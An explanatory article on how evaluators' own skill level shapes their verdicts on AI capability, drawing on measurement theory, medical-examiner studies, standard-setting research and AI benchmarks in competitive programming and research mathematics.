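# How evaluators' own rank in a skill distorts their judgments of AI capability

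## Comparing a result with other people, with a fixed standard, or with oneself

The capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is which problems it can solve, how well and how often. Researchers, companies and governments measure it with standard sets of problems, known as benchmarks, and by asking people who know a field to try the system. In both cases, an evaluator has to turn the result into a judgment such as "weak", "useful" or "expert-level". The evaluator's rank, meaning how their own skill in the tested area compares with other people's, can distort that judgment. A specialist near the top of a field may call a system weak although it outperforms most people who work there, and a beginner may overlook faults that the specialist would catch at once.

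Competitive programming provides unusually good data. Contestants write short programs to solve algorithmic puzzles against the clock, and an automatic judge passes or fails each program. The website Codeforces gives every contestant an Elo rating, which rises when they beat other contestants and falls when they lose. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on problems from Codeforces and two international championships, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 83.1% of the easy problems, 53.5% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Its rating of 2,116 put it in the top 1.5% of human contestants.

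Olympiad medallists on the team analysed the failures, and the team concluded that there was a "significant gap to human grandmaster levels". Grandmaster is one of the highest titles on Codeforces. An evaluator with a rating of 2,100 could read the same table and fairly call the model an equal. Another with a rating of 1,000, a little below the middle of the field, could accurately call it "far better than me". On the usual Elo formula, a contestant rated *A* finishes ahead of one rated *B* with probability 1/(1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)), so the model would beat the second evaluator more than 99 times in 100.

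None of the three has to dispute any of the figures. Even the zero on hard problems is consistent with a rating in the top 1.5%. The benchmark counts a problem as hard if its difficulty is above 3,000, and a contestant rated 3,000 would solve a problem of difficulty 3,000 half the time. By the same formula, a human rated 2,116 would solve it about once in 160 tries.

The medallists' verdict was also correct for the comparison they chose. They set out to check reports that AI outperformed elite human programmers, said they were comparing the models with that elite, and found that the models fell short. The verdict becomes misleading when people repeat it without the comparison. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), which appeared in the same month, compared o4-mini-high and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the medal thresholds of past IOI and ICPC finals. It found medal-level results and concluded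 that the reasoning abilities of such models "rival those of top human competitors". The two verdicts may differ partly because past finals may have been in the models' training data, whereas Zheng and colleagues collected problems as contests took place to reduce that risk. But they also differ because one paper measured the models against a medal threshold and the other against grandmasters.

AI has since closed the gap at the IOI itself. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, reports that a specialised AI system scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 problems, under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. The best human scored 498.27, and the gold medal threshold was 361.12.

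### Relative and absolute readings

Educational psychologists developed a vocabulary for these comparisons in the 1960s, as the testing specialist W. James Popham recounts in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), an ASCD article for teachers. Robert Glaser, later a professor at the University of Pittsburgh, had tested trainee bomber crews during the Second World War. Testers then compared each trainee's score with the scores of earlier trainees, which suited a military that wanted the best people for a limited number of places. By the late 1950s, though, Glaser advocated teaching materials that brought nearly every student close to full marks, and teachers learned nothing useful from ranking students whose scores were almost the same.

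In a 1963 article, Glaser distinguished two kinds of measure. Criterion-referenced measures "depend upon an absolute standard of quality", while norm-referenced measures "depend upon a relative standard" (quoted in Fulcher and Svalberg, 2013, *Limited aspects of reality*). Glaser and Klaus had published an example a year earlier. A machinist may be an apprentice, a journeyman or a master, and an examiner can list the tasks that a person at each level must be able to do. Whether a given machinist can do them does not depend on how many other machinists can.

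In a norm-referenced reading, the evaluator interprets a result by where it falls within a reference group, the people chosen for comparison. For a criterion-referenced reading, the evaluator compares the result with a fixed description of what must be done, regardless of who else can do it.

Popham and Husek pointed out in 1969 that much of traditional test theory worked badly for criterion-referenced tests, as Livingston (1980) recounts in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*. Traditional theory depends on spread in scores, because a test that ranks people needs questions that some of them get right and others get wrong. A question that everybody answers correctly does not help rank them. A test against a fixed standard may need that same question, since the aim may be for everybody to answer it correctly. Makers of AI benchmarks face the same choice when they decide whether to retire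 problems that all current systems solve. Those problems no longer separate one system from another, but they still show something that the systems can do.

Glaser's definition caused some confusion. Livingston notes that it combined an absolute standard with a description of behaviour, and that later writers stressed one or the other. *Criterion-Referenced Tests* (1972), a paper for a meeting of measurement specialists, reports that definitions by then differed so much that the same test could be norm-referenced under one and criterion-referenced under another. Many people also began to equate the criterion with a cut score, the lowest score that counts as a pass. Fulcher and Svalberg regard that as a corruption of the idea, because judges can set a pass mark without any clear account of what the people who pass can do.

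Popham later responded to the confusion by arguing that only interpretations of tests, not the tests themselves, are norm-referenced or criterion-referenced. The article for ASCD gives the example of a pupil who gets 90% right on a spelling test drawn from a list of 250 difficult words. Measured against the list, the score means that the pupil has mastered about 90% of the words. Measured against other pupils, the same score on the same test might fall at the 30th, the 78th or the 98th percentile, depending on how well they spell.

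The programming results can also be read both ways. "Top 1.5% of contestants" is a position in a group. "Solved 53.5% of medium problems" sounds like a report against a fixed standard, but that standard depends partly on people, because Zheng and colleagues sorted problems into easy, medium and hard by the ratings of the humans who can solve them. The assessment theorist William Angoff argued that norms lie behind most criteria, as No More Marking's *can criterion referencing work* reports. He is partly right, since people usually decide what to demand of a machinist, or a machine, with some idea of what machinists can manage. The distinction still holds, because once examiners have fixed the list of tasks, they can check a performance against it without asking how anyone else did, and two evaluators of very different rank can run the same check.

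### Oneself as the reference group

Many informal judgments of AI are instead self-referenced, meaning that evaluators interpret a result by whether it is better or worse than their own work. A mathematician might see a system make an error and remark that no competent person would have made it, or a programmer might find generated code clumsier than what they would have written. Formally, this is a norm-referenced reading whose reference group has one member, the evaluator. Evaluators seldom state that they are making this comparison, and often may not notice it.

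There is evidence that people judge others by comparing them with themselves. Dunning and Hayes (1996), in *Evidence for Egocentric Comparison in Social Judgment*, ran three studies of why people disagree about others' traits and abilities. The results suggested that people use their own behaviour as the norm, and in one study 71% of participants reported having compared the other person's behaviour with their own. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) review earlier work with similar implications. For example, pleasant and friendly people consider those qualities more central to excellent leadership than other people do. These studies concern people judging people, and the 71% is a self-report. The studies make it likely that evaluators of AI do something similar, but they do not show how often, or whether careful professional evaluation removes the habit.

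A self-referenced verdict shows how the system compares with one person, but other people can use it only if they know how skilled that person is.

### Percentiles, standard deviations and the group behind them

A percentile is the percentage of the reference group that a performance beats. Percentiles are easy to grasp, but equal gaps in percentile don't always mean equal gaps in skill, so a second unit helps. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely skill varies within a group. If skill follows the bell-shaped normal curve, with most people near the average and few at either end, each percentile corresponds to a fixed number of SDs above or below the average.

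| Percentile | Distance above the average | People at or above this level |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0 SD | 1 in 2 |
| 84th | 1 SD | about 1 in 6 |
| 99th | 2.33 SD | 1 in 100 |
| 99.9th | 3.09 SD | 1 in 1,000 |

Less than one percentile point separates the last two rows, but the distance in skill is 0.76 SD. Starting from the average, a climb of 0.76 SD leads all the way to the 78th percentile. An evaluator at the 99.9th percentile therefore looks down on a system at the 99th across the same distance that an average member of the group looks up at somebody who beats 78% of them. The gap that the top evaluator sees is real. What the evaluator may not see is how few people stand in it. (The normal curve is a convenient assumption here. Real skills can depart from it, most of all at the extremes.)

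Self-referenced judgments can mislead when they are pooled. If the system stands at *s* and the evaluator at *e*, both in SDs from the group mean, the percentile depends only on *s*, while the self-referenced verdict depends on *s* − *e*. For a system at 2.33, that verdict is +2.33 for an average member of the group and −0.76 for an evaluator at 3.09. Suppose 100 evaluators, drawn at random from the group, each report accurately whether a system at the 99th percentile is better than they are. About 99 will say that it is, and the share of such answers recovers the percentile. If all 100 come from the top 1%, none of them will say so. Every answer is still accurate, but the verdict is unanimous because of how the evaluators were chosen.

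A percentile has no meaning without a named reference group. On an invented scale, people who practise some skill for a living average 0 with an SD of 1, all adults average −2 with the same SD, and specialists average 2 with an SD of 0.5. A system that scores 1.5 beats 93% of practitioners, 99.98% of adults and only 16% of specialists, and a headline could cite any of these figures.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it claimed that the model had scored around the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing test for American lawyers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, kept the reported score of 298 out of 400 but compared it with different groups of test-takers. The score was near the 90th percentile among people who took the Illinois exam in February, most of whom had already failed in July. It was at about the 68th percentile among July candidates,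 the 62nd among first-time candidates, and the 48th among those who passed. The last two figures are estimates that assume normally distributed scores, and the researchers behind the original figure rejected the lower percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Martínez also questioned how the essays had been graded, a dispute about the score itself that changing the comparison group cannot settle.

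Definitions of "human-level" AI use very different groups of people for comparison. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. According to *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), the "Levels of AGI" scheme of Morris and colleagues uses the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) use the population of the world. They describe each task's demands in fixed terms, then calibrate its difficulty as −log(*p*), where *p* is the estimated share of humanity that would succeed. With base-10 logarithms, a task that one person in a thousand can do is at level 3. Their scale therefore combines a fixed standard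 with a comparison to other people, although *p* is extrapolated by language models from narrower samples. How researchers recruit and test people for these comparisons matters as much as which group they say they are using.

Percentiles also stop being informative once a system outranks everyone. The winning system at the 2026 olympiad beat every contestant, so a norm-referenced reading gives no further information about it, just as ranking gave none about Glaser's successful students. Its score of 535.4 out of 600 still shows that it did not solve everything.

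### Where an evaluator's rank could enter

The claim is that an evaluator's rank changes their verdict on an AI system even when the system's performance stays the same. An expert's harsh verdict does not always support this claim. If a job requires work at the 99.9th percentile, a specialist who fails a system at the 99th has applied the right standard. Distortion occurs when the evaluator or the audience treats that failure as a measure of what the system can do in general.

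Evaluators' own rank in a skill could distort their judgments of AI capability in several ways. Most directly, they may treat their own level as the pass mark. They may also choose tests from the part of the field they know best, which is their strongest area but not most other people's. Experts may underrate a system's success because they no longer notice what less skilled people find hard, which is known as the expert blind spot. Less skilled evaluators may be unable to tell excellent work from work that only looks excellent, and their errors can favour the system.

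A tester's skill may also affect elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, attempts and help used to bring out what an AI system can do. If a skilled tester gets better work from the same system than a beginner does, high rank raises the measured performance while making the tester judge it more harshly. An expert who misjudges how far a system has come in their field will forecast its progress from the wrong starting point.

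## Taking one's own performance as the standard

Suppose an evaluator gives an AI system a task, does the same task and compares the results. A simple model shows how much the outcome depends on the evaluator's rank. Skill has an SD of 1 in the reference group, and each performance equals skill plus independent normal noise, also with an SD of 1. If the system's skill is *s* and the evaluator's is *e*, the gap between their performances averages *s* − *e* and has an SD of √2, because both performances contribute noise. The system wins with probability Φ((*s* − *e*)/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal curve below *x*.

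A system at the 99th percentile has *s* = 2.33. It wins about 30% of comparisons, Φ(−0.54), against an evaluator at the 99.9th percentile (*e* = 3.09), and about 95%, Φ(1.65), against a median evaluator.

| Percentile of the AI system | Wins against a median evaluator | Wins against an evaluator at the 99th percentile | Wins against an evaluator at the 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 50% | 5% | 1% |
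| 84th | 76% | 17% | 7% |
| 99th | 95% | 50% | 30% |
| 99.9th | 99% | 71% | 50% |

A system that climbs from the 50th percentile to the 84th has overtaken a third of the people in the field. An evaluator at the 99.9th percentile sees its win rate against their own work rise only from 1% to 7%, and may fairly report that it still loses nearly every time. The median evaluator misses progress near the top of the field. When a system climbs from the 99th percentile to the 99.9th, its win rate against that evaluator rises from 95% to 99%, a change that would take hundreds of trials to detect.

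Informal testing widens the disagreement. Suppose evaluators compare themselves with the 99th-percentile system on five tasks and judge whichever does better on most of them to be more capable. Evaluators at the 99.9th percentile will conclude 84% of the time that the system is worse than they are. Median evaluators will conclude this less than once in 800 such tests.

Many evaluators compare the system's work with what they imagine they would have produced, without redoing the task. If they imagine their own average performance, the system meets that standard with probability Φ(*s* − *e*), which is 22% for the evaluator at the 99.9th percentile and 99% for the median one. But evaluators may remember their work as better than it usually is. The best of ten attempts is, on average, 1.54 SD above a person's usual level. If evaluators hold the system's ordinary output to that standard, it succeeds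 about 1% of the time with the top evaluator and 78% of the time with the median one.

The model puts all skill on one scale, which is a strong assumption for AI. A system that recalls every relevant theorem may still choose a hopeless approach to a proof. No single value of *s* describes such a system, and two evaluators of equal rank can reach opposite judgments of it because they weigh the parts of the job differently. The amount of noise is also arbitrary. With half as much, the 99th-percentile system beats the top evaluator only 14% of the time and the median evaluator almost always. With twice as much, the figures are 39% and 79%. The size of the gap depends on the noise, but the system always beats the median evaluator more often than the top one.

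### Skilled examiners and severe marks

All this assumes that evaluators measure others against themselves. Medical training is a good place to check, because senior doctors regularly grade junior ones and researchers can test the graders' own skills. Kogan, Conforti and colleagues (2010) predicted that doctors with better clinical skills would mark trainees more harshly. They had 43 physicians each see eight "standardised patients", people trained to play a patient the same way for every doctor and to score the doctor afterwards. The physicians then watched videos of trainees working from scripts and marked them on a standard form. Those who took better medical histories gave lower marks for interviewing, with a correlation of −0.49 after adjusting for teaching experience.

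*What drives faculty ratings of residents' clinical skills?* (2010), apparently the full report on the same group, gives a correlation of −0.55 between 44 physicians' own skill and their marks for interviewing. If the relationship is linear, skill accounts for about 30% of the variation in those marks, and an examiner who is one SD more skilled than a colleague marks about half an SD lower. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly −0.73 to −0.30. Other correlations between the physicians' skills and their marks, including marks for physical examination and organisation, fell between −0.35 and −0.42. Severity, a judge's steady tendency to give lower marks than other judges for the same work, was associated with the physicians' skill but had no detectable link to their experience.

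Self-comparison predicts this pattern, but other causes are possible. A doctor who takes thorough histories may hold trainees to a higher standard, or may simply notice a missing question that a less thorough colleague overlooks. The trainees followed scripts set at levels from unsatisfactory to superior, so the examiners' marks could be checked against a right answer. A correlation between skill and severity doesn't show which examiners came closer to that answer. The difference matters for AI because an expert who spots more faults reports more accurately, while one who applies a stricter standard may see the same faults as everybody else and call them disqualifying.

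The team also interviewed the examiners about how they had arrived at their marks. Kogan, Conforti and colleagues (2011), in *Opening the black box of clinical skills assessment via observation*, report that many used themselves as a frame of reference, most often comparing the trainee with how they believed they practised. One examiner said of how a trainee announced bad news, "I would never do that." Another wondered whether it was fair to expect of a junior doctor what a senior one would expect of themselves, so at least some examiners saw the problem. Self-comparison could also make examiners generous. One credited a trainee for habitually checking information with the patient, because it "took me a while to learn".

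The examiners also compared trainees with others at the same stage, with practising doctors (some of whom they thought poor) and with what the patient needed. Some could not name a standard and spoke of a gut feeling. Many switched standards, even within a single encounter. If evaluators of AI do the same, a review that calls a system "weak at statistics" and "good at writing" may be comparing its statistics with a professional statistician's and its writing with an average office worker's.

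It is uncertain how often evaluators compare others with themselves. In *Pre-clerkship EPA assessments*, Meyer, Harvey and colleagues (2022) asked nine doctors to think aloud while they watched videos of medical students taking histories and examining patients. The researchers coded 764 remarks by theme. Only 20 of them, under 3%, appealed to the assessor's own opinion or way of doing the task, while about two-thirds concerned the student's performance. This counts against the view that examiners constantly measure trainees against themselves.

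Part of the explanation may be that people seldom state their standard. The largest category in the study was remarks about what the student was doing, typically with a judgment that it was good or bad. An assessor who calls a question "good" has applied some standard without saying whose. The marking scales also differed. Meyer's assessors had to decide how much supervision a student needed, which is a question with a practical answer. Kogan's examiners used a form that ran from unsatisfactory to superior, and had to decide for themselves what those words meant.

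Meyer and colleagues also showed each assessor one student they had taught and one they had never seen. Assessors were more likely to draw on earlier performances when judging the familiar student, and more likely to compare the student with themselves and doubt their ability to assess when judging the stranger. With only nine assessors, this evidence is merely suggestive, but someone trying a new AI system for the first time also has no earlier performances to draw on, and may likewise compare it with themselves.

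Examiners can judge others by their own habits without consciously comparing themselves with them. In *Assessing clinical reasoning in the OSCE* (Régent, Thampy and Singh, 2023), 16 examiners marked recordings of students explaining how they would diagnose a patient. The examiners judged the students partly by their own "illness scripts", the mental outlines doctors build up of how a disease usually presents. These scripts shape what an examiner expects a good answer to contain. A programmer who reads generated code with a preferred solution in mind could penalise a sound alternative in the same way.

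These examiners all judged human trainees, so applying the findings to AI is an inference. A direct test would measure evaluators' skill on a set of tasks, have them all rate the same AI answers to similar tasks, and check whether the more skilled evaluators gave lower ratings after accounting for the faults they correctly found.

### Motives for a self-based standard

Dunning and colleagues suggest that people disagree about someone else's ability, and many hold flattering views of their own, partly because they define excellence by their own strengths. They have less room to do this when the criteria for competence are clear. By that logic, an evaluator can more easily substitute a personal standard when asked "Is this system a good mathematician?" than when asked "Can it prove these twenty theorems?", although experts may also have sound reasons for valuing different qualities.

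Beauregard and Dunning (1998) compared how high and low performers judged other people. According to the summary in *Self-Enhancement, Self-Protection and Ingroup Bias* (Ransom, Kast and Shelly, 2015), low performers rated everyone fairly positively, whether the other person's score was high, medium or low. High performers distinguished between the three levels and rated the people they had beaten rather negatively.

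The noise model can't produce the first of these results. In that model, even a low-ranking evaluator loses by more to a better opponent, and so should be able to tell a strong performance from a weak one. Ransom and colleagues explain the pattern by motive. In their account, poor performers mark everyone generously so that they can still think well of themselves, while high performers mark the people below them harshly to make their own achievement stand out. If they are right, the distortion should be largest where a skill matters most to the evaluator's pride or income, which for a professional usually means their speciality. However, Beauregard and Dunning's participants were rating other people, and an evaluator may feel no rivalry with a computer program, or may feel much more than they would with a person.

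### Pass marks that absorb the judges' own level

The obvious remedy is to fix a pass mark in advance and hold every candidate to it, human or machine, but somebody has to choose the mark, and examination boards usually ask experts. Many use a method that William Angoff described in 1971. Each judge on a panel imagines a group of candidates who are only just competent, then estimates what percentage of them would answer each question correctly. If a judge's estimates for a three-question test are 80%, 60% and 40%, the average is 60%, so the judge expects a barely competent candidate to get 60% of the marks. The average across the panel becomes the pass mark.

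The method asks judges to think about other people, so their own ability to answer the questions should not matter. Chang, Dziuban and Hynes tested this in *Does A Standard Reflect Minimal Competency Of Examinees Or Judge Competency?* (1996). Seventeen judges set a standard for a 122-question certification test for high-school economics teachers while taking the test themselves. They tended to set higher standards on the questions they answered correctly than on those they got wrong. Their standards were also more consistent on the questions they answered correctly.

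Verheggen, Muijtjens and colleagues (2006) measured this effect in *Is an Angoff Standard an Indication of Minimal Competence...?*. Thirteen doctors training in psychiatry judged two sets of 60 questions from a medical students' examination, six months apart, estimating what share of barely competent students would answer each question correctly. Judges in an Angoff panel normally see the correct answers, but these doctors had to supply their own. On average, they expected about 55% of the students to answer a question correctly when they knew the answer themselves, 9.3 percentage points more than when they did not.

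Neither result proves that knowledge moved the estimates. Some questions are easier, and both judges and students tend to get those right. Even judges who estimated every percentage exactly would therefore give higher figures for the questions they knew. To isolate the effect of knowledge, researchers would have to compare judges who knew the answer with judges who did not on the same question. Verheggen and colleagues instead compared each judge's estimates across different questions, which mixes the effect of knowledge with that of question difficulty. The 9.3 points are best read as an upper estimate of the effect of knowing the answer.

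Even at full size, the effect on a pass mark is modest. A judge who can answer 90% of the questions would set a cut score about 2.8 points higher than an otherwise identical judge who can answer 60% of them (0.3 × 9.3). The judges differed far more for reasons unconnected with any particular question. On the questions they could answer, the most lenient judge expected 27% of barely competent students to succeed in the first set and 22% in the second, while one of the strictest expected 69% and 74%. If each had set the pass mark alone, the lenient judge would have passed students whom the strict judge would have failed by a wide margin.

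About 74% of the variance in the judges' severity was stable over the six months between the two sets. The very lenient judge accounts for a good part of that. Without this judge, the stable share falls to about 52%, calculated from the variances that Verheggen and colleagues report. That is still a large share for people who had received the same briefing and helped run the same course. Statistical methods can correct for such steady severity when several judges rate the same material. Verheggen and colleagues did not test whether the strict judges were also more knowledgeable, so the study does not show how much of the severity came from rank.

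Giving judges the correct answers would make them agree more, since they would no longer differ in what they knew. But Verheggen and colleagues point out that students face the questions without that help, and that a judge who sees an unfamiliar answer tends to reason backwards from it and underestimate the question's difficulty. The estimates would then be "consistently off the mark". People who grade an AI system against a list of answers risk the same error when they judge which of its mistakes were inexcusable.

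The researchers recommend choosing judges who could answer every question. This may well make the estimates more accurate, but they did not check any judge's estimates against real students' results. According to their own data, it would also raise the pass mark. If a laboratory asks leading specialists what score on a professional examination would show that an AI system is "minimally competent", that score will be fixed, public and the same for every system, but it may still partly reflect the specialists' own level. Anyone who uses it later will assume it is criterion-referenced, because nothing about it would show if it were partly self-referenced.

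### A "mediocre" graduate student

Perhaps the best-known comparison between an AI system and people of a particular rank comes from Terence Tao, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal. In September 2024 Tao tried OpenAI's model o1 on difficult mathematical problems. He reported that it could reach a correct and well-written solution with a lot of hints, but that it did not produce the key ideas on its own and made some non-trivial mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2024). He said the experience was roughly like advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", and that earlier models had been closer to an "actually incompetent" one.

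Tao was comparing working with o1 to working with graduate students in mathematics, presumably like those he advises, rather than measuring the model against himself. His rank still influenced the remark, because it determined whom he could compare the model with. A schoolteacher who had tried the same model would have thought of pupils, and would probably have chosen a more flattering word than "mediocre".

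Tao's word "mediocre" is misleading outside his reference group of graduate students. If the average doctoral student in mathematics were 2 SD above the average of everyone who has studied the subject at university, that student would outperform about 98% of the larger group. The 2 SD figure is invented, but some gap must exist, since departments select their doctoral students. The result therefore sounds poor to readers who remember only "mediocre" and impressive to those who remember only "graduate student". Tao's hints also gave o1 a great deal of help, so his remark doesn't place its unaided work at any percentile.

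OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026), an article on the company's educational site, quotes Tao's phrase about the mediocre student as the starting point of a change of mind and calls his later verdict "much warmer". The article omits his observation that o1 was better than the models before it. Tao had ranked o1 low, but he had also reported progress from incompetent to mediocre, and that progress was more useful to a reader interested in where AI was heading.

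By March 2026, Tao considered AI models "ready for primetime", because in mathematics and theoretical physics AI now "saves more time than it wastes". He was using it to search the literature, write code, draw plots, run calculations and find out quickly whether an idea was worth pursuing. According to OpenAI's paraphrase, he found the models of that time useful assistants but not peers.

Tao's two verdicts use different standards, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much AI improved. In 2024 he placed a model among graduate students. In 2026 he compared his own working day with and without AI, and a tool can pass that test while remaining far below its user in skill. A professor may save hours by giving a literature search to an assistant who could never have written the resulting paper. The later standard is more useful to other people in one respect, because they can understand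 what Tao gains from the system without knowing how good a mediocre graduate student is. But it still depends on Tao's own abilities, since the time a system saves varies with how quickly the user would have done the work alone and how quickly they can catch its mistakes.

"Not peers", on the other hand, is again a comparison with the evaluator's own level, and with a very small group of people. A mathematician can be among the best in the world without being Tao's peer.

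### Attention to the flaws that remain

Experts might become harder to please even if they never compare a system with themselves. When a program fails on half of its tasks, a programmer has little reason to study any single failure. When it fails on three in a hundred, the programmer uses it for everything, stops noticing the successes, and remembers each failure because it interrupted the work. Complaints may then become more frequent and more detailed as the system improves. If this argument is right, attention to small faults leads skilled users to undervalue the latest gains and expect too little of the next ones.

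The argument comes from the experience of people who write software with AI every day, and they have offered no data for it. It is somewhat plausible, since teachers and editors also tend to criticize work most sharply when it is nearly good enough. But frustration may rise for a simpler reason: people trust a better system with harder and more important work, so each mistake does more harm.

An experiment could test whether experts' frustration in daily use comes from higher stakes or from paying more attention to the remaining faults than to the successes. Researchers would show experts the output of several generations of a system on a fixed set of tasks, without identifying the generations and with nothing depending on the result. If the experts' ratings rose in step with the number of tasks solved, higher stakes would explain the frustration. If the ratings lagged behind and the comments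 on each remaining fault grew longer, the experts' attention to faults would explain it.

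## Testing AI in one's own speciality

Evaluators have good reason to test an AI system in the field they know best, since they can write realistic questions and check the answers without help. But this is also the field in which the system is least likely to outperform them.

Suppose an evaluator's skill levels in ten fields are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, and an AI system is 1 SD above the mean in all ten. Averaged across the fields, the system is expected to lead the evaluator by 1 SD. But the evaluator's highest level of the ten is expected to be 1.54, so the system trails by about 0.5 SD in that field.

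| Evaluator's field | Evaluator's average level | AI system's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.54 | −0.54 |
| Second best | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Third best | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Fifth best | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Worst | −1.54 | 2.54 |

If many such evaluators each test the system in their best field, and measure its skill and their own perfectly, 82% will find the system worse than they are. If they chose the field at random, only 16% would.

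These evaluators are average across the ten fields, and the system outranks them in most of them. It looks weak only because they each test it in their own speciality. Pooling their reports doesn't help, because ten evaluators with ten different specialities could publish a survey of every field in which the system trails in nearly all of them. Readers might conclude that people outperform it in every field, although it beats each evaluator in about eight of the ten.

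The size of the effect depends on how strongly a person's skills correlate and how narrowly they specialise. People who are good at one thing are often good at related things, and if levels in any two fields correlate at 0.5, the best of the ten averages only 1.09 and the system's deficit almost vanishes. Specialisation makes the effect larger. A professional has spent years on one field and may test the system on a small part of it. With 100 narrow specialities instead of ten fields, the best one averages 2.51.

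AI systems are also better in some fields than in others. If companies train their models hardest on programming and mathematics, programmers and mathematicians see these models at their best and may expect too much of them elsewhere. Testing in one's own field can therefore lead an evaluator to overestimate a system as well as underestimate it.

### What a low pass rate means

Evaluators also decide how hard to make the questions. Test designers often describe difficulty with a formula named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, which puts ability and difficulty on the same scale:

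P = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

P is the probability of a correct answer. When ability equals difficulty, it is 50%. The Elo formula for programming contests has the same shape, with about 174 rating points to each unit of the Rasch scale. (These units are not SDs.)

An AI system with an ability of 2 passes 27% of questions at difficulty 3 and 88% of questions at difficulty 0. Someone who heard only the percentages might think they came from two different systems. Ability equals the difficulty plus ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the pass rate. This gives 3 − 1 = 2 for the hard questions and 0 + 2 = 2 for the easy ones.

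The hard questions are the better test of this system. In the Rasch model, the information a question gives about ability is P(1 − P), which is 0.197 for the hard questions and 0.105 for the easy ones. An evaluator would need nearly twice as many easy questions to estimate the system's ability equally well. Hard questions also show progress more clearly. If the system's ability rises from 2 to 3, its pass rate climbs from 27% to 50% on the hard set, but only from 88% to 95% on the easy one. But questions can be too hard. At difficulty 5, the system would fail 95% of the time, and each question would give less information than an easy one.

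Specialists can reasonably set hard questions, but they would be mistaken to read a score of 27% as weakness, as if it were a school exam mark. A person with an ability of 0 would pass only 5% of the same questions.

Tests on unsolved problems are the extreme case. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them, and *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an AI agent solved 9 of 353, or 2.5%. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, chosen for their interest and difficulty. The models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored 0%. Nobody had solved any of the 68 when the test began, so it would be a mistake to read 3% as a dismal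 result.

### First Proof

In First Proof, a series of AI tests that began in February 2026, research mathematicians choose both the field and the difficulty by posing problems from their own unpublished work. "We start with things that we care about," says Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University, one of the founders, in a New York Times interview reprinted in The Star as *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test*.

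*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) presents a first batch of ten questions, each from the research of a different member of the 11-person team. Each question already had a proof of about five pages or less that had never appeared online. The team was not trying to trip up AI models, and it avoided questions about pictures, which the models handled badly. It published the questions on 5 February and the answers on 13 February. In between, anyone could try any system on the questions with any amount of help, and there was no formal grading.

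Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the best public models solved two of the ten FirstProof questions in the team's own trials. Unreleased systems did better. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, report that most of the experts consulted accepted six proofs by Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which gave no answer to the other four questions. One of the six proofs was approved by only five of its seven reviewers. None of the seven found an error, and they disagreed only about how much detail a publishable proof needs.

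OpenAI judged at least five of its model's proofs likely to be correct (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). Its staff sometimes suggested strategies worth retrying, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts. Together, the two companies' systems appear to have solved eight of the ten problems.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter test, with results in June. Seventeen mathematicians, alone or in groups of two or three, supplied ten problems that needed a nonstandard insight and had a proof of at most eight pages. The organisers ran the AI systems themselves, allowed only publicly available models, and gave each system 24 hours and no human help. Three of the four entries were harnesses, programs that call one or more models many times and have them check the work. Two or three specialists, from a pool of thirty,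 graded each anonymised proof as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The first two grades counted as a pass.

The third batch, in October, allowed proofs of up to 12 pages. Wrong answers now lost marks, so a system was better off submitting nothing than guessing. First Proof (2026) reports that at least one system solved each of the ten problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the scores of all five systems.

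| Batch | AI system | Solved, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | Aletheia (Google DeepMind) | 6, one of them disputed |
| February | Unreleased OpenAI model | at least 5 |
| February | Best public models, in the team's own trials | 2 |
| June | ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus University) | 6 |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 |
| June | Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 5 |
| June | Momus (Princeton) | 1 |
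| October | ProofCouncil | 9 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 7 |
| October | MerLean | 4 |
| October | Siege (Anthropic) | 3 |
| October | Humanize, on the open-weight model Kimi K3 | 0 |

In June, ProofCouncil returned nothing for one problem because of errors at OpenAI's end, and the organisers found it plausible that it would otherwise have solved the problem. In October, Siege declined to answer five problems. The batches also used different problems, so ProofCouncil's rise from six to nine is not an exact measure of progress.

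### A human score of ten by construction

Two days after the June results, Castelvecchi (2026) reported in the Nature news story *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best system scored 6 out of 10, and concluded that the models "didn’t live up to the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians". The Aperiodical (2026), a mathematics site, described the human result more bluntly: "humans solved all problems".

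The humans were bound to get a perfect score, because a problem entered the test only if its contributors had already solved it. No single mathematician attempted all ten problems, so the human total combines the work of ten separate groups. As in the survey by ten specialists, each group worked in its best field, but here it also chose a question it knew it could answer.

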